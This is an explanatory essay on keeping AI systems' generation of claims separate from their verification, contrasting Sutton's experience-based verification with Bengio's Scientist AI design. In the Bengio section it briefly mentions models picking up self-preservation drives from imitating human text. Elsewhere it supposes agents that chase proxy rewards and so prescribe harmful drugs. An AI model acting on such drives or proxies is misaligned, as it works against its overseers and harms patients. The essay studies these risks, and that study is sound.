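# Separating the creation of knowledge from its verification in AI systems, and keeping human beliefs out of what they learn

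## What it means to separate making knowledge from checking it

Separating the creation of knowledge from its verification is a design principle for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system may produce a claim by any means, including guesswork, but a separate process decides whether to keep it. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. It matters for AI because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that people wrote, which includes some of their false beliefs. Designers who want a system to find out what is true therefore need a check that does not depend on people's opinions. Researchers disagree about how far such a check is possible. "Beliefs" here refers to beliefs about matters of fact, not to what people want or value.

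Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to prevent heart attacks. Most published articles that mention it state that it works. Many of those articles cite each other, and the citations lead back to a few observational studies that compared people who happened to take the drug with people who did not. People who take a preventive drug may also exercise more and smoke less, so a difference between the groups may not come from the drug. Then researchers run one large, careful trial. They randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, so that only chance can make the groups differ in other ways, and find the same number of heart attacks in both groups. What should an AI system that has read all of this tell a patient who asks whether the drug works?

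The drug is invented, but medicine has many real cases like it. Two much-cited studies of 1993 proposed that vitamin E protects the heart. Large randomised trials contradicted them, but *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) found other researchers still defending the benefit afterwards. Similarly, an observational study of 1996 claimed that estrogen lowers older women's risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a randomised trial refuted the claim in 2004. *When Medical Studies Go Wrong*, a journalist's account, reports that 29 articles nevertheless cited the 1996 study favourably, 14 were equivocal and four were unfavourable. Anyone who went by the majority of those articles would accept the refuted claim. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted 396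 reversals of medical practice, so these two cases are not isolated.

### Generator, verifier and human validator

The *generator* is the part of a system that proposes claims, proofs, programs or answers. The *verifier* determines whether a proposal is accepted, and may be a proof checker, a test, an experiment, another model or a person. A person whose judgement serves as all or part of the verifier is a *human validator*. In the drug case, the observational studies were the generator and the trial is the verifier. If a panel of physicians reads the trial report and votes on whether to believe it, the panel members are human validators, and the trial and the panel together are the verifier.

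Separating the creation of knowledge from its verification requires that the verdict on a claim depend only on the claim and the evidence. If V(c, e) is the verdict on claim c given evidence e, it must be the same whether a professor, a language model or a machine that strings words together at random proposed c, and whether 5 or 95 per cent of physicians find c plausible. The trial comes close to meeting this condition, because the number of heart attacks among patients on the placebo does not depend on opinions published in journals. Counting articles fails completely, because it measures how many people find the claim plausible.

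A verifier that accepts every claim also meets this condition, so separation alone does not guarantee quality. A verifier is *sound* if it rejects what is false and *complete* if it accepts what is true. Neither property is enough alone, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. A working proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules, so it will not accept a false theorem, but it will reject a true one if the proof has a gap. A clinical trial is neither perfectly sound nor perfectly complete, because an inert drug occasionally passes by chance and a small trial can miss a real benefit.

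### Discovery and justification

For a long time philosophers did not separate making knowledge from checking it. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon held that the right procedure for finding a truth also established it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* dates the change to the nineteenth century, when more and more writers came to judge a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observation, regardless of how its author reached it.

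*Experience and Prediction* (Reichenbach, 1938) gave the two sides their standard names, the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. Reichenbach used them for the familiar difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to others. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps. In his account, the theory of knowledge replaces it with a chain of defensible steps and leaves the actual thinking to psychology. His distinction does not quite match the one between generator and verifier, because the defensible chain must still correspond to what the thinker thought.

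Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934) is closer to the engineering principle. He wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". Testing starts only after someone has put the idea forward. The tester deduces predictions from it, selects those that current theory does not imply, especially those it contradicts, and compares them with experiment. A failed prediction counts against the whole theory, but success supports it only for the time being, and Popper refused to call a theory true or even probable however many of its predictions succeeded. He also asked that science admit only statements that different people can test for themselves.

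If a system accepts every claim provisionally, it has to record why it accepted each one. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose storing each piece of knowledge outside the model that produced it, along with the conditions under which it holds, where it came from, and whether it was observed, inferred or hypothesised. Their scheme treats a model's confident prediction as a judgement, so it would be an error to record it as an observed fact. A system can record who produced a claim and still keep creation separate from verification, as long as it uses that record to trace mistakes and not to decide whether the claim is correct.

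Popper's position has two weak spots. First, he conceded that no disproof is ever conclusive, since a defender can always call the experiment unreliable. Second, his answer to this problem was a set of rules of method that he openly described as conventions, so somebody has to adopt them.

The word "irrelevant" is also a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later philosophers treat discovery as reasoning that people can do better or worse, though they agree that no method of discovery guarantees a correct result. The quality of the generator also affects how likely an accepted claim is to be true. Suppose a share p of the generator's claims are true, and the verifier accepts true claims at rate a and false ones at rate b. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior*, the probability that an accepted claim is true, is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.05, the posterior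 is 0.94 when half of the generator's claims are true, but 0.14 when one in a hundred is true. The posterior is independent of p only when b is zero, meaning that the verifier is perfectly sound. A proof checker can approach that standard, but a drug trial can't. The verdict on a claim should therefore not depend on where the claim came from, but the trust that an accepted claim deserves does depend on its origin unless the verifier never accepts a false claim.

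### How a language model learns

Engineers usually train a language model in stages. *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) describes the first, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Each prediction incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word the author wrote, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. Suppose that nine in ten sentences about the drug go on to state that it prevents heart attacks and one in ten that it doesn't. Without other clues, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the first continuation a probability of 0.9. The penalty doesn't measure whether the drug works. The model can do better by using context, for instance by expecting the negative sentence in a report of the trial, so it may well learn who tends to write what, but it is still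 being trained to predict the writer's next word.

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Commonly, the reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The engineers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. If the raters believe the drug works, an answer that recommends it will tend to score well.

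In a further stage of training, a program grades the model's work. The model attempts a problem many times, and the program runs its code, compares its final number with a known answer, or passes its proof to a checker. Training then makes whatever led to the passing attempts more likely. The generator and the verifier are clearly separate here, because the program checks only the result and not how the model reached it. But no program can determine by computation alone whether a drug prevents heart attacks. It can only compare the model's answer with an answer key that somebody wrote.

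### Where human beliefs get in

People's beliefs can enter such a system through the training text, the labels and ratings, the verifier, and the choice of questions.

Training text is an unbalanced record of the evidence even before anyone's opinion affects it. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on a study by Lisa Bero and colleagues, reports that a quarter of the trials behind a set of new drug applications were never published in a journal, and that most of these had unfavourable results. A model that learns from journals cannot learn from those trials. Models can also repeat outdated verdicts. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 1,535 medical questions that the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews the evidence on treatments, had examined more than once. Its verdict had changed on 512 of them. When the team put those 512 questions to eight language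 models released between 2023 and early 2025, between 32 and 41 per cent of the answers matched the outdated verdict.

That sounds worse than it is, because with three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information), blind guessing would match the outdated one about a third of the time. Vladika and colleagues found more telling evidence in the training data of one fully open model, where the titles of earlier reviews appeared more often than those of later ones because they had had longer to spread across the web. But age alone does not determine which version a model learns. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models' accuracy on earlier versions of guidelines was only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on the current versions.

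Labels and ratings carry beliefs more directly, because the model learns to match a person's opinion. Even a careful labeller can be wrong. Someone using an answer key based on the earlier Cochrane reviews would now mark correct answers wrong on a third of those re-reviewed questions.

A verifier can share the generator's beliefs, most obviously when it is another language model trained on the same text. To judge the drug case, it would have to weigh one strong trial against many weak articles. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) asked 22 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical readout of the models' internal activity did 25 to 27 percentage points better, but it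 relied largely on wording and did not transfer between topics. Giving a model the right document only partly helps. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the updated guideline, and even the strongest recognised the revision 20.1 percentage points more often than it fully incorporated it into its advice. Human verifiers can also find reasons to reject a result. Defenders of vitamin E argued that the trials had enrolled different participants or measured different outcomes, an escape that Popper said is always open, though such objections are sometimes correct.

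The choice of questions is the hardest of the four to see. From the 1970s doctors knew that certain extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and they prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recalls that they had no verified evidence that this prevented deaths. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the strategy and found that two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, increased sudden deaths. Even a perfectly sound verifier would not have revealed this if it had been asked only whether the drugs suppress extra heartbeats. People chose that measure because they falsely believed that fewer extra beats means fewer deaths. A verified result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that the trial randomised 1,498 patients with a recent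 heart attack and many extra beats, and questions whether its result justifies barring flecainide for everyone with coronary disease.

### Five views and four questions

Valiant gives a reason to doubt that a learner can protect itself from false instruction. He defines an *educable* system as one that learns from experience, accepts explicit instruction and chains together what it learned from both. He points out that nothing in this definition enables the system to verify what it is told, and he calls this a fundamental vulnerability in people as much as in machines. A student of quantum mechanics, for example, cannot repeat all the experiments behind the lectures. Such a learner can use *belief choice*, accepting a claim because of its source or because it fits what the learner already believes, or attempt *belief verification*, testing the claim against the world. Separation, as defined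 above, requires belief verification. Valiant doubts that verification can ever be enough, since nobody can go back and check an event from centuries ago, and he expects any machine that learns on its own to need a careful policy about whom to trust. In present systems, he notes, human trainers mostly make that choice by selecting the examples.

Five views have grown up about how to fill the gap.

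1. A system should keep only the knowledge that it can check against its own experience, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the verification principle. It would trust the drug as far as it could predict what happens to patients and then observe the outcome.
2. A system should learn human statements as claims that somebody made. Its training data would record that an article asserts the benefit, and leave open whether the benefit exists.
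3. A capable model already has an internal estimate of whether the drug works, whatever it tells the patient. The task is to read that estimate out without relying on labels from people who may be wrong.
4. Human judges should stay, under fixed rules that leave them very little to decide. A physician might rule on one disputed step in the argument about the trial, and never on the drug as a whole.
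5. Human judgement cannot be taken out. Somebody chose heart attacks as the thing to count, and somebody decided that the trial was careful.

These views overlap, and a designer could combine several of them. Their holders part over four questions that experiments and calculations can at least partly answer:

1. Does a system learn better without human examples?
2. Does marking a claim as someone's statement keep a model from believing it?
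3. How far can proof checkers, tests and experiments replace human judgement?
4. Do people judge better when a protocol fixes what they see and what they decide?

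## The view that a system must check its own knowledge against experience

Any AI system with a lot of knowledge will have some of it wrong, so someone or something has to find the errors. In November 2001 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), wrote three short notes about who or what should do this. In the first, he observed that designers found it easier to correct a system's knowledge themselves than to build a system that could correct its own (Sutton, 2001). He thought this reliance on designers held the whole field back, because a system that depends on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in their heads.

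In the third note, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton stated the verification principle, which says that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as the system itself can verify it. He argued that pieces of knowledge interact in unforeseen ways, and each addition creates more interactions. If people have to find the resulting errors, the system can grow only as large as people can monitor. His example was early chess programs, whose programmers wrote rules for what to play in each kind of position. The rules multiplied and interfered with each other, and programs that searched through possible moves overtook the rule-based ones.

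Sutton wanted to keep a system's knowledge correct, including the knowledge that people have given it. If someone types "birds have wings" into a database, the database will keep the sentence whether or not it is true, whereas a system that can test the sentence does not have to rely on the person who entered it.

A system may verify its knowledge at one level but not at another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves by searching through the positions they could lead to. In Sutton's account, this search verified that a move was good. But the search could not reach the end of the game, so Deep Blue had to rate the positions where the search stopped. It used a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. If those people overrated some kind of position, even a flawless search would favour moves that led to it. Sutton noted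 that the backgammon program TD-Gammon went one level deeper, because it assessed and improved its own scoring function.

Large language models count against part of this argument. They hold far more knowledge than any team could monitor, so the limit on size that Sutton described in 2001 has not held. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he responds that people still keep that knowledge correct by fixing errors in the last stages of training and then freezing the model. The outdated medical verdicts in the previous section suggest that his worry about correctness was better founded.

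### Grounded and verifiable knowledge

In the second note, Sutton (2001) distinguished grounded knowledge from verifiable knowledge. Knowledge is *grounded* if it connects to what the system senses and does. It is *verifiable* if the system also has a test that can expose a mistake. A robot with a camera and a chair detector has grounded knowledge of chairs, because certain images set the detector off. If a cardboard box sets it off too, only a person can point out the error. But if the robot also has a routine for sitting down and can measure whether it succeeded, it can try to sit on the box, fail, and adjust the detector without help.

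Because of this independence, the robot's concept of a chair differs slightly from a person's. It has learned to recognise things it can sit on, which include some low walls but not a broken chair. Sutton accepted this, and wanted a system to maintain its own representations even if they don't match people's.

He also warned that verification takes much more work than assertion. Anyone can write down that the lunchroom is one floor below. To verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and getting past people on the way, and a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton thought the robots of the time usually lacked such a test. They could recognise a doorway, but if they failed to get through it, they did not use that failure to improve how they recognised doorways.

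### How a prediction corrects itself

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, is a way for a system to correct its predictions as it goes along. Let V(s) be the system's estimate of the future reward it can expect from situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it updates the estimate:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

The number g, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the number a sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between what the system expects now and what it expected a moment ago.

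If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and g = 1, then V(s) is its estimated chance of winning. The program might rate its position at 0.5, capture a piece, and rate the new position at 0.8. The game is not over, so r is 0. With a = 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53, without a person supplying the correction. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), Sutton explains that the rise in expected success also reinforces the move that caused it, so the program can learn from a capture before the game ends.

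But 0.8 is itself only an estimate. Suppose the program loses this game and every later game that passes through the same two positions. The first loss lowers the later position's estimate from 0.8 to 0.72. The earlier position's estimate, now 0.53, keeps rising through the fourth game because the later one is still higher, and starts to fall in the fifth. Errors can therefore spread from one estimate to another for a while, and only real outcomes stop them.

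The same update works for any signal that a system can sense, and Sutton builds a theory of knowledge on it. He told Patel that an agent's knowledge consists of statements about its stream of sensations, actions and rewards, so the agent can test them against that stream. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) identifies a difficulty with this, using data from a person operating a robotic arm. Two learned predictors estimated the angle of the arm's elbow roughly 2.5 seconds ahead. One rose and fell before the signal did. The other only followed the signal, yet it had the lower error throughout the trial.

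A system that selected predictors by lowest error would have kept the one that did not predict. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy alone does not turn a prediction into knowledge. They add that in working applications, such as bionic limbs and laser welding, engineers still specify by hand what the system predicts and how it uses the result. This does not refute the verification principle, but it means the system needs a better test than accuracy, and so far people have supplied that test.

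### Rewards that come from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the argument to the training of language models. Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton object to *human prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good provides a grounded reward for the recipe, whereas an expert who rates the recipe by reading it is prejudging it.

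They also argue from history that a system that cannot test its ideas against the world will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on expert reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing it against the world. This history supports testing more than it supports keeping human ideas out, since the people who overturned those theories had grown up with them.

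Supporters of the view disagree about using human material. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), from Sutton's group, prioritizes ordinary experience over special training sets and human assistance, because human input does not scale with computing power. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned Go without human games. But Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that a system should encounter human culture as part of its experience and learn from it. Sutton also has no objection to prior knowledge, as long as the system can go on to check it.

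Grounded rewards alone do not keep human beliefs out. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes heart rate and energy consumption, but also sales and likes. If a health assistant is rewarded for likes, and most readers believe that a useless drug works, it will learn to recommend the drug. A patient's report of pain is different because it describes an effect rather than judging a claim.

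### Discovery as variation, evaluation and retention

In a recorded 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton extended the argument to science. He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system tries many things, finds out which work, and keeps the best. Natural selection and the scientific method both follow this pattern, and he credited earlier writers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett, with pointing it out. The variation has to be partly blind because the answer isn't known in advance.

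Sutton argued that generative models' output varies because they choose each word partly by chance, but that training by imitation gives them no way to evaluate it as they produce it. He also claimed that their output may be novel, when it comes from chance, or good, when it comes from the training data, but never both at once. This does not follow, because a model can combine facts from two documents into a conclusion that neither author reached, and that conclusion may be true. Sutton's narrower claim, that a model cannot recognise its own successes, is also open to dispute, because some researchers think capable models already have an internal estimate of what is true.

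The criticism also covers fewer systems than it seems to. As The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) points out, it applies to models that do not evaluate their own output while running, and a language model with search, a verifier or reinforcement learning can form part of a discovery system. Sutton counts the programming tool Claude Code and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the systems capable of discovery. AlphaFold fits his argument poorly, because it learned largely from shapes that laboratories had already determined, and he holds that learning from examples cannot produce discovery.

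### Maker and checker in one system

Separation, as defined in the previous section, allows the verifier to be anywhere. For example, one team can propose a drug and an unconnected hospital can run the trial. But Sutton wants creation and verification to be distinct functions inside a single system. In the design he described to Patel, a policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, and the system adjusts the policy as that estimate rises or falls. He wants something similar within the neural network itself. His group's *continual backpropagation* algorithm creates a new candidate by occasionally resetting a little-used unit to small random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether the new unit is useful.

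A system that checks its own knowledge against experience does not have to wait for people to check it. When human text runs short, engineers train models on synthetic data, which they generate by computer. Javed told Sequoia Capital that human expertise remains the bottleneck with this approach, because somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good.

The drawback is that the maker controls which evidence the checker gets. If a chess program wrongly gives a move a low value, it will stop playing the move, so no experience can correct the value. Reinforcement learning has methods that address this problem by making an agent try actions out of optimism or curiosity, and Silver and Sutton want to develop them further. But without enough exploration, the system's existing beliefs determine which evidence it collects, even if each update responds fairly to that evidence. An outside checker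 that chooses its own tests avoids this problem.

### People still choose the reward

One objection is that a person has to decide what counts as success, so human judgement still enters through the reward. Sutton does not deny this. He told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary", and in his 2026 talk he made full autonomy depend on someone giving the system a goal. His design limits this influence by keeping factual knowledge separate from the goal. The agent's model of what its actions lead to learns from everything the agent senses, of which the reward is only a small part, so two agents with opposite goals could learn the same facts about a drug.

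This is a good answer if the reward is what people really want, but the reward is often a stand-in, as suppressing extra heartbeats was for preventing deaths. An agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe the same harmful drugs. If its experience included the deaths, its model could have predicted them, but the reward would have given it no reason to avoid them.

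Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. A neural network would combine measured signals into a reward suited to the user's goal, and user feedback would adjust the combination over time. The system would optimise measured signals at the lower level and human satisfaction at the upper one. People would judge consequences instead of proposals, which is an improvement, but the correction would work only if they noticed the harm and traced it to the right cause. Doctors did not trace the harm caused by the heart drugs to those drugs until there was a randomised trial. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

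### Claims that no experience can test

Many claims concern things that a system will never encounter, or will encounter only once or very late. Sutton's strictest answer is to leave such claims out of what the system is expected to know. *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans* (2025) quotes his rule "Don't ask the agent to know what it can't verify". The rule is consistent with requiring a system to check its own knowledge, but a system that followed it would know very little history.

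Sutton's theory of knowledge suggests a less drastic answer. He held that much mental activity consists of making predictions, including predictions about what would happen if the agent did something (Sutton, 2000). A claim about a medieval siege might then become a prediction about what an archaeologist would find by digging at the site. This works only to the extent that the past has left traces, and different past events may have left the same traces.

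Sutton relies on temporal-difference learning when outcomes are slow to arrive. Patel asked how an agent could learn to run a start-up that might pay off only after ten years. Sutton replied that a value function predicts the eventual outcome, so each sign of progress raises the prediction, and that increase rewards the step that produced it. But the value function must first learn which signs indicate progress from companies whose outcomes are already known. For a new kind of drug, early signs may mislead just as the extra heartbeats did. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials will still take time, and suggest that such delays may usefully slow AI self-improvement.

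To check a claim about a one-off event, a system has to generalise from similar cases. Sutton told Patel that the field has no good automated methods for making systems generalise well, and that when systems do, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. His assessment implies that checking one-off claims still relies on people for a step he wants to automate.

The remaining option is to let the system read what others have written and treat the reading as experience. Patel suggested that language models already learn this way, since they predict the next word and adjust when they are wrong. Sutton answered that they are learning what a person would say, not what the world will do. A system that reads about the useless heart drug can keep correctly predicting that the next article will praise it, without learning that the drug doesn't work.

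## The view that human statements should be learned as claims, not as facts

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, shares Sutton's complaint that language models learn only what people would say, but he wants to keep the human text. He plans to relabel it so that a system reading an article learns that somebody made a claim, and has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. He calls the design Scientist AI and founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build it. When LawZero launched, Fortune (2025) reported that its models would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer.

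Bengio's main motive is safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Their remedy would also keep out human beliefs, because a system that treats text as something to explain has no reason to copy the writer's goals or opinions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this requires only a new training objective and a new way of processing the data, though both are large changes.

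### How contextualization relabels text

The first step is *contextualization*, in which a program rewrites the training data so that each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, with the place and date, and leaves open whether it is true. Anything that is not clearly a factual observation is treated as a communication act. In his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in this category, alongside tweets.

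The rewriting turns sentences that may be false into sentences that are true. For example, the Earth does not constantly accelerate upwards, but it is true that the Flat Earth Society made that claim in its FAQ. The rewriting also works for sentences that make no claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is either true or false that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" on some occasion. A system trained on such records never has to treat a false sentence as correct to fit its data.

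In the drug example from the first section, the system would record each favourable article as a claim by its authors, in a certain journal and year, that the drug prevents heart attacks. It would record the numbers of heart attacks in the trial as factual observations. It would not record as fact that the drug works, or that it doesn't.

The boundary between facts and claims is less clear than the definition makes it seem. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a sentence to record as fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements, rather than measurements, program outputs or proofs. Before 1989, a curator who allowed such conclusions might have recorded as fact that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths, a belief the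 strict definition would have excluded.

The numbers from a trial usually reach a dataset through a report, so even under the strict definition, someone has to decide whether to record them as measurements or as claims by the report's authors. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may occasionally record something wrongly, and suggest data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations.

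### The rule that truth must be a hidden variable

Bengio and colleagues also require that whenever someone asserts X, the system include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion. With relabelling alone, a system could fit a dataset of communication acts by learning who tends to say what, as a language model does, without ever representing whether any of it is true.

"X is true" is then a *latent variable*, a quantity that does not appear directly in the data but helps explain it. Other latent variables for the same article might be that its author misread a study or wanted to sell the drug. Bengio explained in his talk that the rule forces the model to estimate whether each claim in its training data was true, as well as whether somebody made it.

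Bengio and colleagues expect most explanations to rely on these truth variables, because one fact can account for many records. If a compound has a certain property, that fact helps explain why laboratories in different countries report it, why textbooks mention it and why a measurement came out as it did. Without the fact, the system would need a separate explanation for each record. Facts also constrain each other, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be true.

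A user can ask the trained system about people or about the world. It answers as a language model would if the question is whether someone would write X, but gives its own estimate if the question is whether X is true.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much these two answers can differ. Suppose the system initially gives a probability of 0.5 to X, the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks. Suppose also that a source asserts X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.6 if it is false, since authors often repeat popular claims that are false. Each independent assertion then multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Three of them multiply the odds by about 2.37, which raises the probability to 0.70.

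If two of the three authors copied the other one, they would have asserted X whether or not it was true, so their articles add no evidence. The odds rise by a factor of only 4/3, and the probability of X rises to 0.57.

Then a large trial finds no benefit. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 if the drug is useless and 0.05 if it works. The result is 18 times more likely if X is false, so the system divides the odds of X by 18.

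| What the system assumes about the sources | Factor from the claims | Probability of X after the claims | Probability of X after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Three sources, two of them copies | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Thirty independent sources | (4/3)³⁰ ≈ 5,600 | more than 0.999 | 0.997 |

After the trial, a system that saw three independent sources gives X a probability of 0.12 of being true. But it gives a probability of 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.6, or about 0.62, that the next independent author will assert X. Both probabilities are correct, but a system that only predicts text needs only the second.

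The bottom row shows how contextualization can fail. Suppose thirty articles all rely on one study, and the system wrongly treats them as independent. Although it has correctly labelled every article as a communication act, it will still be 99.7 per cent sure that the drug works after the trial has found no benefit. The system must therefore also work out who copied whom. The dates and sources in the records help, and Bengio and colleagues allow one statement to cause another, but the system has to learn the pattern of copying from the data.

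Their framework also has variables that represent which observations reached the dataset. In principle, a system could use these to learn that companies often leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and then treat the absence of an expected trial as a bad sign.

The example also shows that this view relaxes the first section's condition for separation, because the verdict depends partly on how many people find a claim plausible. The system weighs an opinion by how often people who assert such things tend to be right, so a popular belief still raises the probability of X, but a measurement can lower it by more.

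### The Explainer and the Predictor

Scientist AI has one part that proposes explanations and another that judges them, which LawZero's *Research* describes as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The generator is the *Explainer*. Given a question or a record, it suggests a small set of latent statements that might bear on it, for example that all the favourable articles rely on one study. The estimator is the *Predictor*, which gives each suggestion a probability and also estimates how likely the answer would be if the suggestion were true. If z stands for the possible states of affairs, the system combines these estimates by the law of total probability:

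P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose that after the trial the Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that two of the three authors copied the other, and 0.4 that they wrote independently. The probability that the drug works is then 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 0.09. The Predictor can also answer directly, without using explanations, which is faster, but Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be less consistent. They compare an explanation to a proof sketch, because someone who has seen a good sketch can be more confident in a conjecture than someone who has to guess from the conjecture alone.

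The Explainer can suggest any explanation, however inventive, because each one affects the answer only to the extent that the Predictor rates it probable. But an explanation that the Explainer never suggests can't affect the average, so if it doesn't suggest copying, the answer stays at 0.12. The two parts also learn from the same dataset, so a gap in the data can cause errors in both.

Unlike the checker Sutton wanted, the Predictor judges a claim by how well it fits existing records. It cannot test the claim by, for example, sitting on a chair to see whether it holds. In his talk, Bengio compared the Predictor to a theoretical scientist, who tries to understand the data but doesn't plan experiments.

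Training is supposed to make the Predictor's direct answers agree with the answers it reaches through explanations. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models are consistent in this way without such training. Each test item gave a model a short set of records, such as reports from one to three sources and the sources' track records. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of a claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. Potash then compared the direct answer with the one implied by the other estimates.

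The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from the implied ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. The best models can therefore get close to this part of the Scientist AI design without its training.

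However, a model's answers can be consistent and still inaccurate. On a log-odds scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were off from the correct probability by 0.34 on average, about four times the gap between its direct and implied answers. Still, in every model larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, which could help a designer find unreliable answers without a human-written answer key. Potash points out that part of this connection is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The check would miss a false belief that affected both estimates equally.

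### The posterior as the training target

The second change is to the training objective. Instead of penalising a model for mispredicting the author's next word, Bengio and colleagues want a penalty that is lowest when the Predictor's answers match the posterior. If D is the contextualized dataset and P₀ is the prior, the target for a statement y in a context x is:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The penalty must be zero if the Predictor gives exactly this probability for every question, and greater than zero otherwise. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how the world could have produced the data, and favours shorter programs. Scientific consensus has no special status in this scheme. A theory stated by scientists is a hypothesis that becomes more or less probable depending on how well it agrees with direct observations.

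They define a Predictor as honest if it reports the posterior without regard to the report's effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the posterior can be wrong if the data is thin or the prior is bad. In 1985, an honest Predictor might well have given a high probability to the claim that the heart drugs saved lives.

Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to avoid unjustified confidence. They choose a small number ρ and count it as a failure if the Predictor gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, with a matching rule for probabilities near zero. If ρ is 0.1, for example, answering 0.96 when the posterior is 0.85 is a failure. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and the result follows from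 that assumption in a few lines. The proof does not show that any real training method converges.

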